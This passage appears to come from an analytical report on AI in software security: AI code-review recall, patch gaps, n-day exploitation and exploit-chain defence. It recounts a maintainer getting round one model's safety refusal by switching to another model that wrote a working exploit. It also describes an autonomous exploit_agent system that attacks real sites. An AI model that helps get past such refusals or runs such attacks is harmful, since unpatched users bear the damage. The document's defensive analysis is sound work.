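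CodeRabbit had the same weakness. It identified 16 of 24 flaws when the evidence was in files that the pull request touched, but none of seven when some of the evidence was elsewhere. Giving a model the whole repository may not solve this. Chen and colleagues let a Codex agent search the code freely in three cases where the reviewer had to compare the change with similar but unconnected code elsewhere in the program. Over two runs of each case, the agent blocked the change four times out of six but never found the actual flaw. Three cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that a reviewer needs to know which other code to compare, and a developer can often identify that code in a sentence.

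The eight models did worse on logic errors than on memory errors, averaging 51.5% and 73.1%. Part of the gap comes from V8, which has many of the logic errors and is difficult for other reasons, but every model also did worse on logic errors in the other projects. Missing checks are a common kind of logic error. When PRGuard's two versions were given only the diff, the first blocked one of 12 changes that lacked a necessary check, for the wrong reason, and the second blocked none. With the surrounding code, further rounds of checking and a library of known mechanisms, they blocked six and five respectively.

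Some of these gaps are closing quickly. GPT-6 Sol found 58 flaws that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had missed, and missed only four that the older model had found. It improved on logic errors by about 24 percentage points. Software makers should rerun the review on recently merged changes whenever a much better model comes out. Reviewing the last thousand changes at 60 cents each costs $600.

### Adding more reviewers

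It seems obvious that several reviewers should catch nearly everything. Grok missed 21.9% of the flaws, GPT-6 Sol 23.8% and GLM 25.3%. If they made their mistakes independently, the chance that all three would miss the same flaw would be

0.219 × 0.238 × 0.253 = 0.013

Together they would find about 99% of the 265 flaws and miss three or four. They actually found 238, or 89.8%, and missed 27. Adding Opus brought the total to 241, and the other four models added just one more.

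So the reviewers tend to miss the same flaws. If the eight models made mistakes independently, fewer than one flaw would be expected to escape them all. Instead, 23 did, though some of these may have been found and marked as missed because the grading was too strict. The three models in Echo's comparison, which searched whole projects, overlapped in their findings about as little as chance would predict. Each found only a small share of the issues, and which ones it found may have depended largely on where it happened to look. When models review a single diff, they all look at the same few files, so the flaws that remain are mostly too hard for all of them.

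The extra reviewers are also expensive for what they add. Suppose, for illustration, that one change in 1,000 introduces a vulnerability. Reviewing all 1,000 changes with Opus costs $440 and has a 74% chance of catching it. Using Grok, GPT-6 Sol and GLM together costs $8,790 and raises the chance to about 90%. The extra 16 points cost $8,350, or roughly $53,000 for each additional flaw caught. A browser maker might consider that good value, but a small project would do better to spend the money fixing what the first reviewer reports.

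Changing the harness can also get more from a model. Anthropic's Defending Code harness raised Opus's recall from 73.8% to 81.5% on the 260 changes it completed. It found six flaws that no model had found with an ordinary coding harness, though each of the reports on those six contained at least 14 findings. The typical cost rose about tenfold, to $3.65. OpenAI's Codex Security lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's recall by 8.3 points at five times the average cost, mostly because it left out uncertain findings and reported nothing, which may be sensible on ordinary changes. A software maker can't tell from a product's name whether a harness will raise or lower recall, so it should test the harness on past flaws in its own code.

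### False alarms

SecPRBench doesn't measure false alarms. Each of its main tasks contains a flaw. The models also reviewed a repaired version of each change, but nobody checked whether the other problems they reported there were real. Opus reported an average of 2.2 problems on the repaired versions. If it reports as many on ordinary changes, 1,000 reviews would produce 2,200 findings, which would take a developer about 183 hours to read at five minutes each. That time would cost far more than the $440 in AI fees.

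Chen and colleagues did test PRGuard on 50 harmless changes. It wrongly blocked five with one model and four with another. In the example above, where one change in 1,000 has a real vulnerability, even the lower error rate of 8% would mean about 80 wrongly blocked changes for each vulnerable one. The true rate may be lower, because all 50 harmless changes were complete repairs of security flaws, which a reviewer has more reason to suspect than a change to a button's colour.

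Software makers can limit false alarms by letting the AI reviewer comment on any change but block one only when it has a test that demonstrates the flaw. Developers who keep getting false alarms will start ignoring the reviewer, even when it is right. Writing a test takes the model a few more minutes, but it spares developers from judging an argument. Some flaws are difficult to demonstrate this way. In one of the Firefox flaws in SecPRBench, one part of the browser could read some data while another part was still writing it, and a test that ran the faulty code showed no error. For changes to permissions or to code that handles strangers' input, it makes sense to have a person read the findings even without a test.

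Reviews also vary from one run to the next. When Chen and colleagues repeated reviews of 44 flawed changes, the decision whether to block differed between runs for up to a quarter of them. A developer whose change is blocked shouldn't be able to clear the block by rerunning the review.

### Bugs that human reviewers had missed

The Linux kernel has unusually experienced human reviewers, so it is a hard place for an AI reviewer to be useful. The Linux Foundation's *Sashiko* reads proposed kernel changes and replies to the author's email with comments. Its first stage examines the purpose of the change, the second checks whether the code matches its description, and later ones examine the order of execution, memory, simultaneous access, security and hardware. Further stages merge duplicate complaints and try to refute each one before anyone sees it.

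Sashiko's developers tested it on the bugs fixed by 1,000 recent kernel changes. Running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, it found 53.6% of the bugs. The test included bugs of every kind, and only some were vulnerabilities. In limited manual checks, the false alarm rate was well under 20%, and most of the false alarms were debatable.

This test can't be used to compare Sashiko with human reviewers, because it contains only bugs that they missed. People would score zero on it however good they were. When a human reviewer catches a bug, the author corrects it before the merge, so it never enters the sample. The developers' suggestion that Sashiko is "in some sense" already better than people, because it found bugs they had missed, is therefore not supported by the test. SecPRBench has the same limitation, since each of its flaws was in a change that somebody merged.

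The figure does show how much an AI reviewer might add. If human reviewers stop 60% of bugs, a number chosen only for the example, and Sashiko stops 53.6% of the rest, together they stop about 81%. A team that drops its human reviewers can't assume it will do as well, because neither test measured how often the AI misses bugs that people catch.

### Searching with and without a diff

The 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge should show whether a diff makes flaws easier to find, because it included tasks with and without one. In a full scan, the seven finalists' systems looked for flaws anywhere in a program, as a maker might before a release. In a delta scan, they received a diff and looked for flaws that it introduced. *ATLANTIS*, the winning team's report (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), gives the time limits as 12 hours for a full scan and six for a delta scan. The systems had to prove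 each flaw with an input that made the program fail, and in a delta scan they earned nothing for flaws that existed before the change.

The organisers planted 33 flaws for the full scans and 30 for the delta scans. Zhang, Park and colleagues later ran ordinary fuzzers on the same programs, which found 34 of the 63 flaws. The finalists found 22 flaws that the fuzzers had missed, 15 of them in delta scans. The researchers attribute this to the AI models' ability to reason about the changed lines. Two teams had also built fuzzers that steer towards a chosen piece of code, but those teams found no delta-scan flaws that the others missed.

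The result fits the idea that a diff helps AI find flaws, but it doesn't show how much. The two kinds of task used different flaws, so the twofold difference may not all come from the diff. Most of the nine flaws in two of the full-scan programs were ones that fuzzers can find, because the organisers wanted to test the repairs. That left fewer difficult flaws for the systems to find in full scans.

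The winning team planned to use as much computing time on a few hundred changed lines as on an entire program. Each full scan would get about 1,500 processor cores for 12 hours, and each delta scan would get about 3,000 for six hours, so both would use about 18,000 core-hours. Software makers can do the same, and a much deeper review than the 44-cent one is easy to justify for code that handles passwords or permissions.

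A software maker can run a fairer comparison using its own past flaws. For each flaw, a model reviews the diff that introduced it in one run and the whole program as it was at that moment in another, with the same budget for each run. The difference in recall measures how much reviewing diffs helps the model find flaws in that program.

### Old flaws and a growing number of changes

Change review doesn't cover flaws that are already in the code, though a change can sometimes lead a reviewer to an older flaw nearby. A team that began reviewing every kernel change in 2018 could have caught every new mistake since then and still shipped Copy Fail, because that flaw was already there. Yang and colleagues mention that Google's Big Sleep started from a recent SQLite change and found a loosely related vulnerability before the next release. Reviewers should report such flaws separately, so that an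 author doesn't have to fix somebody else's old code before merging a small change.

The figures in SecPRBench also come from honest mistakes, and changes that someone has deliberately disguised are harder to catch.

The larger problem for most software makers is the number of changes. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025) reports that developers merged an average of 43.2 million pull requests a month in 2025 on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. By August 2026 the figure was about 130 million, according to a chart in GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026). Commits, the saved steps that make up a pull request, rose from 1.4 billion a month in April to 2.9 billion in August.

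These totals include human-written changes, but basilsworkshop (2026), in *Ninety Million Pull Requests*, reports that GitHub's technology chief attributed the growth to AI agents. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026) estimates that by the end of October about 21% of public pull requests carried an AI agent's mark. This estimate is rough and excludes unmarked AI-written changes.

Review can offset some of this growth. If it stops 75% of new flaws, a project can merge four times as many changes before it gains flaws as fast as it would have without review. GitHub's total tripled in about a year, so that margin could disappear quickly, and the people who read the findings and decide what to merge don't have three times as many hours. GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* (2026) acknowledges that the volume has strained several communities, and GitHub now lets maintainers limit how many pull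 requests can be open at once.

Every model in SecPRBench had lower recall on changes that touched more than five files, and an AI agent can rewrite 50 files as easily as five. The test also left out changes above 30 files or 2,000 lines, so the 75% may not hold for the biggest changes. A maker can set a size limit and ask authors to split larger changes into parts that each have one purpose, which takes little extra work for an author who uses an AI agent. Exceptions are reasonable for mechanical edits, such as renaming a function everywhere, if a tool can confirm that the author changed nothing else.

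Operators who don't write their own software can still review changes to their configuration in the same way. If they keep firewall rules, account permissions and server settings in files, each change produces a diff. A reviewer can then ask why a change meant to help one supplier opens a database to the whole internet. An operator is better placed than any outsider to review these changes, because they are usually short and the operator decides what the rules should be.

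## Getting a fix to users before it reveals the flaw

A small diff helps a reviewer catch a new flaw, but a security fix is usually a small diff too, and attackers can read it as soon as it is public. An attacker who might find nothing by searching a million lines of code can learn from a ten-line fix which file contains the flaw and roughly what is wrong with it. Using that knowledge against people who haven't installed the fix yet is called an n-day attack.

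### Working backwards from a fix

Researchers automated part of this long before capable AI existed. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues (2008) compared Microsoft programs before and after an update. Many security fixes add a check that rejects dangerous input, so the inputs that fail the new check are the ones the old version mishandles. Their software used these checks to produce exploits for five programs, typically within minutes. It didn't work on every kind of fix, but they argued that defenders should assume attackers could do the same. They also warned against spreading an update over a long period, because attackers who receive it early can attack users who are still waiting.

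For most flaws, though, it still took a skilled person to notice which change affected security, understand why the developer made it, reconstruct the flaw and write an exploit. Louis Nyffenegger of PentesterLab (2026) argued in March that AI favours defenders. In July he wrote that he still believes this, but that the delay created by this skilled work is disappearing. An attacker can find the relevant change in minutes and have a model explain it in seconds, and if the explanation is wrong, asking again takes almost no effort. Researchers are automating the remaining steps too. *PoCEvolve* (2026) describes a system that builds test exploits from the fix alone, and its survey of public records found that fixes commonly lack an accompanying detailed report.

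### From private report to installation

Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor, maintains cohttp, a library that programs written in OCaml use to serve web pages. In August 2026 he received a private report of a path traversal flaw that Claude Fable had found. Such a flaw lets a visitor read files outside the folder that a web server is supposed to share. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes what happened after he received the report.

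Before studying the proposed fix in detail, he asked his AI agent to look for problems in how the affected code handles file paths. Fable refused because of its security safeguards, but DeepSeek V4 Pro found several related flaws, and his agent wrote an exploit that worked against a local server in under a minute. He then opened a public pull request with the fix so that more people could check it. About ten minutes later, his website began receiving requests that tried this kind of attack.

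Outsiders can learn something different at each stage of a repair like this one:

| Stage | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|
| Private report | Nothing, unless somebody talks or another searcher finds the same flaw |
| Writing the fix | Nothing if developers work in private, but otherwise their questions, drafts and test results |
| Public pull request or commit | The changed lines, and often a test that triggers the flaw |
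| Release | The new version, which they can compare with the old one even without source code |
| Advisory | The affected versions, the severity and the kind of flaw |
| Installation | Often, which internet-facing machines still run the old version |

Ideally, the maker publishes the change, the release and the advisory together. For cohttp, outsiders could read the fix for at least eight days before users could install it. Cornelißen (2026), in *Zehn Minuten vom Patch zum Angriff*, dates the pull request to 14 August and the release to 28 August, while Madhavapeddy's post dates the release to 22 August.

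Madhavapeddy concludes that a rumour of a flaw is now enough for attackers to find it. His experiment doesn't quite show that, because he pointed the agent at the affected code, which most rumours wouldn't identify, and the agent found related flaws. The requests to his website could be a coincidence, since automated scanners try path traversal on websites all the time, although he recognised the exact pattern of this flaw.

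Two cases from July support his conclusion better. PentesterLab reports that researchers mentioned a serious flaw in Fastjson, a Java library, before they published the details. Other people started looking and had working exploits before the details came out. The same happened with a flaw in WordPress, the website software. In both cases, knowing that a particular program had a flaw was enough for people to find it. An older experiment that Madhavapeddy cites suggests how much a hint can help. In 2024, an agent running on GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known flaws when it had their public descriptions, and 7% without them.

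### How soon attacks begin

In November Google reported the first known case of attackers turning patches into exploits with no person involved (Google Threat Intelligence Group, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, 2026; summarised in Riley, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, 2026). Google found the system, called exploit_agent, on a server open to the internet. It used several AI models to compare the code of popular web applications before and after each patch announcement. When it identified a likely flaw, it wrote an exploit and ran it.

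The server also held data stolen from victims and scripts for guessing passwords, so some of the data may have come from simpler attacks. The operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The system is still an important change, since only two months earlier Google had said that it hadn't seen fully autonomous attacks on real targets. Google explains the choice of patched flaws by saying that an AI has a limited amount of material to read for each one, which may make them a more efficient target than undiscovered flaws.

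Two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, show how quickly exploits can follow a public announcement. Attackers were already using the flaws as zero-days in late August. According to Riley, security researchers used AI to write working exploits within a day of the announcement. Four days after the announcement, a campaign that probably also used AI-written exploits began hitting hundreds of organisations.

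The security firm Rapid7 tracked 43 serious vulnerabilities that attackers began using in the third quarter of 2026. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the average time from disclosure to attack as three days. Of the 43 flaws, 34 needed neither an account nor any action by a user, so an attacker could use them directly against any exposed machine. Attackers may have more time to prepare when the software is open source, because the fix is sometimes public before the flaw is disclosed. For example, outsiders could read the fix for Copy Fail four weeks before the finders published the flaw.

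Rapid7 doesn't think AI is behind most of this. Only 8% of the reports it tracked mentioned AI as a working part of an attack, and one of its vice presidents complained that company boards confuse the surge in AI-driven discovery with exploitation, "which hasn't materialized". The true share is probably higher, since victims usually see the attack but not who or what wrote the exploit. But even before AI could help, people were exploiting published flaws within days, so fast exploitation doesn't prove that AI was involved.

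Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, reports a more alarming figure. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* puts the average time between a patch and the first exploitation at minus seven days, meaning that attacks begin, on average, a week before the patch. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the average was 63 days in 2018 and minus one in 2024. But this average mixes zero-days with n-days. If attackers exploit four flaws three days after the patch and a fifth 47 days before it, the average is minus seven, even though patching within two days would have protected users against four of the five. The negative average shows that zero-days are a serious problem, but it is no reason to give up on fast patching.

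### Three days compared with sixty

Suppose that a maker publishes a fix and a release at the same time, that attackers have an exploit one day later, and that the program has a million users. In one case, 90% of users install the fix within three days, as they might with automatic updates. In the other, it takes sixty days. The example assumes that the same share of the remaining users installs the fix each day, about 54% in the fast case and 4% in the slow one. If T is the number of days until 90% have installed it, the share of users still exposed after t days is

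10^(−t/T)

A user-day of exposure is one user running the flawed version for one day while an exploit exists. Adding these up from the day E when the exploit is ready gives an average per user of

(T ÷ 2.303) × 10^(−E/T)

The table gives the totals for a million users, including two other values of E for comparison.

| Exploit ready | 90% installed in three days | 90% installed in sixty days |
|---|---|---|
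| After a week | 6,000 user-days | 19.9 million user-days |
| After one day | 605,000 | 25.1 million |
| Immediately | 1.3 million | 26.1 million |

If an exploit appears one day after the fix is released, slow installation causes about 41 times as much exposure as fast installation, although it takes only 20 times as long. The difference in exposure is larger because fast installation protects more than half of the users before the exploit exists, while slow installation protects hardly any.

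Faster attackers have increased exposure most, in relative terms, for users who update quickly. When the time to an exploit falls from a week to a day, exposure rises a hundredfold for fast updaters but only by about a quarter for slow ones, because people who took two months to install updates never got much protection from the attackers' slowness. Fast updaters are still far safer, and would be even if the exploit were ready immediately.

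Publishing the fix too early can undo most of this. The fix for cohttp was public for at least eight days before the release. With an eight-day gap, a million users would be exposed for seven days with nothing to install, adding seven million user-days. The fast case would then total 8.3 million, nearly 14 times as many as with a simultaneous release.

In practice, some machines are never updated. If 2% of the million users never install the fix, they add 7.3 million user-days every year, far more than all the other users in the fast case combined. User-days don't measure harm, because attackers may ignore most of these machines, but they show where a maker can most reduce the opportunity for attack.

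### Releasing and installing sooner

If a project publishes fixes as developers finish them and releases every four weeks, a fix waits two weeks for release on average. Weekly releases cut the wait to three and a half days, but the maker has less time for testing, users have to restart more often, and operators who test each update before installing it have four times as many to test. Some operators will start skipping updates. A maker can keep the frequent releases small by including only security fixes, which makes them less likely to break something. But then every changed line is related to a flaw, so attackers have less code to read to find it.

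Automatic updates do more than frequent releases to move users from the sixty-day curve to the three-day one. They work best when the maker controls the whole path to the user. Madhavapeddy notes that big companies such as Google have built small, frequent updates into their software so that fixes reach users first. He can't do that for the cohttp library, because other people build it into their own programs. Each of them has to adopt the new version, make a release and get it installed, so one fix goes through several patch gaps in a row.

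Automatic updates are risky because a mistake can reach everyone at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted hospitals and airlines. The update reached customers the same way a vulnerability fix would, though it wasn't one.

Hurried patching can also cause outages even when updates aren't automatic. In mid-November 2026, a series of technology failures hit organisations including Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US National Security Agency. The Associated Press (November 2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...*, reports that organisations are racing to patch flaws that AI has found, and that the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to such patching. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that a cyberattack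 had caused the outages or that they were linked. An outage may do less harm than a break-in, but an operator has to consider the risk of one when deciding how fast to patch.

Makers and large operators can limit the damage by updating a few machines first. In the fast case above, trying the fix on 1% of machines for a day before sending it to the rest would roughly double the exposure, from 605,000 user-days to 1.3 million. A three-hour trial would add only about 10% to the exposure and would catch an update that crashes computers as soon as they start, though not a problem that appears only when the accounting department closes its books at the end of the month. For a flaw that attackers are already using, the short trial is usually the better choice.

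If an update fails, going back to the old version brings back the flaw. Operators should know in advance which feature they could switch off, or which machines they could disconnect, until a corrected update arrives.

### Keeping the flaw secret until the release

A maker can also fix the flaw in private and publish the change only when the new version is ready. This would have removed the wait of eight days or more for cohttp, and it has no direct downside for users. But fewer people check the repair, and Madhavapeddy opened his pull request so that more people would. A bad repair can be worse than a late one, because attackers can use it to find a flaw that is still there. A project that usually works in the open also needs a private copy of its code and automatic tests, and its volunteers have to decide who gets access.

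There are also legal limits on keeping a fix private. The licence that covers Linux entitles people who receive the program to its source code, so a distributor can't ship a repaired kernel and keep the source private until everyone has installed it. Closed-source makers don't have this problem, but attackers can still compare their old and new compiled versions, as Brumley and colleagues did in 2008.

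When several organisations ship the same code, they need an embargo, an agreement to keep a flaw secret until a certain date so that everyone can prepare the fix. Copy Fail was disclosed without enough preparation, and many distributions had no repaired kernel when the exploit came out. But an embargo protects users only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime. If an outsider has a 1% chance of finding it each day, the chance over a two-week embargo is about 13%, rising to about 77% if the daily chance is 10%. The duplicate reports that kernel developers receive suggest that rediscovery has become more likely for flaws that AI finds easily. Willison (2026) agrees with Madhavapeddy that such fast rediscovery seems incompatible with existing embargoes. Short embargoes can still make sense, with a few days for distributors to build and test their packages and a plan to release the fix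 at once if the secret gets out.

### Publishing fewer details

Mozilla keeps bug reports private for months, so attackers can't see the finder's explanation or any test page that triggers the flaw. They can still read the fix in Firefox's public source code. Keeping the reports private helps most against attackers who can't work out the flaw and how to trigger it from the fix alone, and AI is making that group smaller.

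Delaying details also hurts defenders. Operators need to know whether a flaw affects them, how urgent the update is and whether they can switch something off in the meantime. Developers of similar programs need to know whether they have made the same mistake. Some of these delays are now accidental. Willison quotes the maintainer of rclone, a file-copying program, who had received about 20 security reports in ten years and then more than 40 in a single month. Getting a CVE number used to take two or three days but now takes three to four weeks, so rclone's releases go out with the number still pending. An attacker who reads the diff doesn't need the number, but an operator whose tools look for CVE numbers may not notice that such a release is urgent.

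A sensible compromise is for the maker to say nothing in public until the release is ready, then immediately publish the affected versions, the severity and any temporary protection. Until most users have updated, the maker can keep the test that triggers the flaw private and run it internally so that nobody reintroduces the flaw. Researchers should also wait for the release rather than announce a discovery early to get credit. As the Fastjson case shows, attackers can learn where to search from an announcement made before a fix is available, while users have nothing to install.

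### Fixes that reveal less

Maintainers have long tried to make security fixes harder to recognise by mixing them with renamed variables, moved code and other unrelated changes. According to PentesterLab, this used to work because few people wanted to read thousands of changed lines. AI models don't get tired, so the extra changes now mostly hinder honest reviewers, who find mistakes harder to spot in a large change.

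Nyffenegger suggests instead that maintainers disguise the reason for a change, for example by presenting a security fix as an optimisation or a routine cleanup. He says he doesn't know whether open-source projects can do this without losing the transparency they depend on. For years, Linux developers drew criticism for giving security fixes only bland descriptions. Red Hat and other distributors choose which changes to copy into older versions, and they may leave out a "cleanup" that is really an urgent repair, which would leave their customers exposed to any attacker who recognised it as a security fix.

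An attacker can also defeat disguise cheaply by having a model examine every change, whatever its description. One of the best models in Yang and colleagues' test cost 44 cents per review. Most attackers could afford that for every change, although recognising a repair is a different task from finding a new flaw.

Nyffenegger's other suggestions are more useful. A maker can do some of the rewriting before the security release, so that the final fix is small and its context is already public without drawing attention. Or it can remove the capability that makes an exploit possible, instead of correcting only the faulty line. For instance, if a web library rejected unusual file paths in one central place, the change would make it harder to tell which page had mishandled them, and would also protect other pages with the same mistake. Broad changes like this need more testing and can break programs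 that relied on the old behaviour.

Some operators can also gain time with virtual patching, which blocks requests that look like the attack before they reach the software. A reader commenting on Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) lists virtual patching among Madhavapeddy's proposals, along with private development and continuous releases. The companies that carry traffic for large websites can add such a filter for all their customers within hours. The filter may block some legitimate visitors, and an attacker can get past it by finding another way to phrase the request, so the operator still has to install the real fix.

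Whichever of these a maker chooses, it should look for similar flaws before publishing the fix. Madhavapeddy's agent found several in cohttp from a one-line instruction, and an attacker reading the pull request could have given an agent the same instruction. A fix that repairs only the reported flaw leads attackers to the others, and even users who install it the same day aren't protected against those.

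## Choosing which link of an exploit chain to break

Even if a software maker searches its code well, reviews each change and ships fixes quickly, some flaws will remain for attackers to use. Users then depend on attackers usually needing several flaws that work together. Defenders have argued since the kill chain paper of 2011 that they only have to break one link of an attack. That is true, but breaking a link usually takes more than repairing one flaw.

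### From a web page to the whole computer

Browser makers assume that some web pages are hostile. A modern browser therefore runs a site's code in a separate process, a running program with its own memory, and confines that process to a sandbox, where it can draw the page but can't open the user's files. When the page needs something outside the sandbox, its process sends a request to the browser's main process, which has far more privileges.

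An attacker who wants to take over the computer from a web page usually has to get through three links:

1. Code execution in the page's process: the victim opens a page, and a flaw in the browser lets the attacker run a program of their own there.
2. Escape from the sandbox: another flaw, often in how the main process handles requests, gives the attacker the browser's own privileges, including access to the user's files.
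3. Control of the operating system: a flaw in the kernel gives the attacker every account and program on the machine.

Some attackers need a fourth link to survive a restart, while others can reach their goal earlier in the chain. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser exploit that would let one website read a visitor's data from another, such as a bank. That attacker doesn't need to control the operating system, so a stronger barrier around the kernel wouldn't protect the visitor's bank data.

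The chance of getting through the whole chain is a product:

P(chain) = P(link 1) × P(link 2, once through link 1) × P(link 3, once through links 1 and 2)

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the same product to estimate the harm from AI-assisted attacks. The product is exact if each link's probability is conditional on the earlier links succeeding. People go wrong when they measure each link separately and multiply the averages.

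For example, suppose a chain has three links, and half of all attackers are experts who get through any link 90% of the time, while the other half are novices who get through 10% of the time. The average success rate per link is 50%, so treating the links as independent gives a 12.5% chance of getting through all three. The true figure is 36.5%, because most attackers who get through the first link are experts, who are likely to get through the next two as well. Anterola and colleagues leave out this kind of correlation to keep their model simple, and a defender who does the same will overestimate the protection that a long chain gives.

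### Ten ways through every link

The next example ignores differences in skill. Suppose each of the three links has ten flaws, any one of which is enough to get an attacker through, and the attacker has a 30% chance of making each flaw work. The attacker fails at a link only if all ten flaws fail, which has a probability of 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. So the attacker gets through each link about 97% of the time, and through all three about 92% of the time.

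Now suppose that the defender works on only one of the links:

| Change to one link | Chance of getting through that link | Chance of getting through all three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 92% |
| Repair one flaw | 96% | 91% |
| Repair five flaws | 83% | 79% |
| Repair nine flaws | 30% | 28% |
| Add a barrier that works against all ten | 5% | 5% |

Repairing one of the ten flaws hardly helps, because the attacker can use another. The barrier lowers the chain's chance of success to about 5%, even with the other two links undefended. The advice that breaking one link is enough is therefore good when the defender adds a barrier, but poor when the defender only repairs a single flaw.

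Nine repairs at one link lower the attacker's chance of completing the chain to 28%, but three repairs at each link lower it only to 77%. In this example a maker would do better to stay at one layer until few flaws remain than to move to a different layer each week, as PentesterLab's Nyffenegger recommends. In a real program, however, the last flaws are the hardest to find.

The 92% figure holds if flaws succeed or fail independently and the attacker can try all of them. An attacker who could try only one flaw for each link, once, would succeed 2.7% of the time. But attackers can practise on their own copy of a browser until something works, so the higher figure is usually more realistic.

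The number of flaws in each link matters most. If each link had only one, repairing any of them would be enough to stop the attacker. Evidence from the Linux kernel and other large, old programs suggests that there are many. Apple's engineers, who study the exploit chains that spyware companies use, describe memory errors as usually interchangeable.

Repairs can also break existing chains, and Nyffenegger expects frequent changes to make it "almost impossible" to keep one working. Whether they do depends on how quickly the attacker can replace a broken link. Suppose a new version comes out every four weeks and always breaks the attacker's chain. If the replacement takes two weeks, the attacker has a working chain half the time; if it takes one day, 96% of the time. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview built one Linux exploit from several already public flaws in under a day, for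 less than $2,000. An attacker who needs new flaws will often take longer, but the trend toward faster exploit development weakens Nyffenegger's argument.

### Routes around a barrier

A barrier is much less useful if attackers can go around it. Suppose the maker puts the 5% barrier at the sandbox escape, so that attackers rarely reach the browser's main process, but the page's process can also send some requests straight to the kernel. A kernel flaw that those requests can reach would give an attacker control of the operating system without involving the main process.

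If an attacker who controls the page's process can use this shortcut half the time, the chance that at least one of the two routes works from there is

1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.97) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.52

The attacker still has to get into the page's process first, so the whole attack has about a 51% chance of succeeding, up from 5%. Making the original barrier perfect would lower that chance only to 49%, while adding a second barrier that cuts the shortcut's chance of success to 5% would lower it to 9%. If the maker had instead put a single 5% barrier at the first link, which both routes share, the attack's chance would be about 5% even with no other barrier.

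For a bigger system, it helps to draw the attacker's routes as an attack graph. The graph shows each situation an attacker might reach, such as controlling the page's process, with arrows for the steps between situations. Security teams used to draw these graphs by hand. In 2002 Oleg Sheyner, Somesh Jha and Jeannette Wing showed how to generate them with a model checker, a program that works out whether a system can ever reach a forbidden state. Each way of reaching that state is a route for the attacker.

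A cut is a set of steps that includes at least one step from every route, so blocking all of them keeps the attacker from the goal. The minimum cut is the smallest or cheapest such set. For example, suppose that the browser's user could also install a malicious program, which would then attack the kernel. The defender's options have these made-up costs:

| What the defender blocks | Cost in months of work |
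|---|---|
| Escape to the browser's main process | 3 |
| Unapproved programs | 2 |
| Code execution in the page's process | 4 |
| Attacks on the kernel from any program | 10 |

The two options that require the least work take five months together, but they leave open the shortcut from the page's process to the kernel. Stopping every route takes at least six months, by blocking both code execution in the page's process and unapproved programs. Protecting the kernel would also stop every route, but it would take ten months. If the attacker's goal were the user's files instead of the operating system, protecting the kernel would not keep them safe, since the malicious program can read the files without attacking the kernel.

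Choosing what to block is harder in large networks because one measure can block steps on many routes. Sheyner, Jha and Wing proved that finding the smallest set of measures that blocks every route is equivalent to a standard problem that computers can't generally solve quickly. They proposed approximating the answer by repeatedly picking the measure that blocks the most remaining routes. Their analysis can also include the probability of each step, for defenders who can't block anything completely.

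An attack graph contains only the routes that somebody knows about or that its builders told the software to consider. The browser's graph could easily have omitted the shortcut, and the 5% barrier would then have looked like a success. Defenders are therefore safer putting a barrier where the design forces all traffic through one place than where the known routes happen to meet.

### Repairs, safer languages and isolation

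Makers have several ways to weaken a link, and the methods differ mostly in how many flaws each one affects:

| Method | What it does to the link | What can still get through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing a flaw | Removes one way through | Every other flaw | One repair and one update |
| A memory-safe language | Prevents most memory errors in the code that uses it | Unsafe sections, old code, errors of logic | Rewriting programs that already work |
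| Isolation | Limits what an attacker gains by controlling one part | Flaws in the boundary, or in what it lets through | Redesign, slower programs, more memory |
| Hardware memory protection | Stops many memory errors as they happen | Errors it can't detect, errors of logic | New chips, which users have to buy |

Most operating systems and browsers are written in C and C++, where programmers must avoid memory errors themselves. Memory-safe languages prevent most of these errors through rules and automatic checks. Consumer Reports' *Apple’s New iPhone Memory Protections Safeguard Devices Against Sophisticated Attacks* lists two such languages, Swift, from Apple, and Rust, which began at Mozilla and has been part of Android since 2021. Consumer Reports has urged software makers to adopt memory-safe languages so that memory errors don't arise.

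But code in a memory-safe language can still contain a memory error. Mythos Preview found one in a virtual machine monitor, the program that keeps a cloud company's customers apart when they share a computer. This program has to control hardware, which requires some operations that the language can't check. A flaw in one of these operations let a customer's virtual machine write into the host's memory, though Mythos Preview couldn't turn it into a working exploit. Developers can mark and count the unchecked sections, so they know where memory errors are still possible and can review that code most closely.

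Safer languages also don't help with logic errors. Writing Wasmtime mostly in Rust didn't prevent the mix-up over table numbers, and a programmer can forget a permission check as easily in Rust as in C.

Isolation works on all kinds of flaws because it assumes that the attacker already controls one part of the program. Firefox provides the best evidence that isolation can stop an AI. Much of the browser's privileged code is written in JavaScript, where objects get their default behaviour from shared templates called prototypes. An attacker who can alter a prototype can change the behaviour of many objects at once. According to Mozilla, researchers have reported several clever ways to use this to escape the sandbox in recent years. Mozilla changed the design instead of repairing each flaw separately, and Firefox now freezes the prototypes by default so that nothing can alter them.

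When Mozilla's engineers later read the logs of their AI searches, they found that the models had tried this kind of escape many times and that the frozen prototypes had stopped them. The engineers wrote that seeing this was more rewarding than finding and fixing more bugs. This one design change blocked every such attempt, whichever flaw a model used to reach the prototypes, so the engineers could prevent these escapes without finding and fixing each flaw.

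Mozilla doesn't say how many attempts it saw, or what share of all attempts they were. At least five of the 12 bug reports that Mozilla published describe other ways the models found across a sandbox boundary. In one, a hijacked page process could send any image to the main process to be used as wallpaper. The attacker would still need a flaw in the image decoder, but the request let them reach the decoder from inside the sandbox. In another, the model escaped through a gap in the checks on data coming out of RLBox, a smaller sandbox that Firefox uses to confine libraries from other developers.

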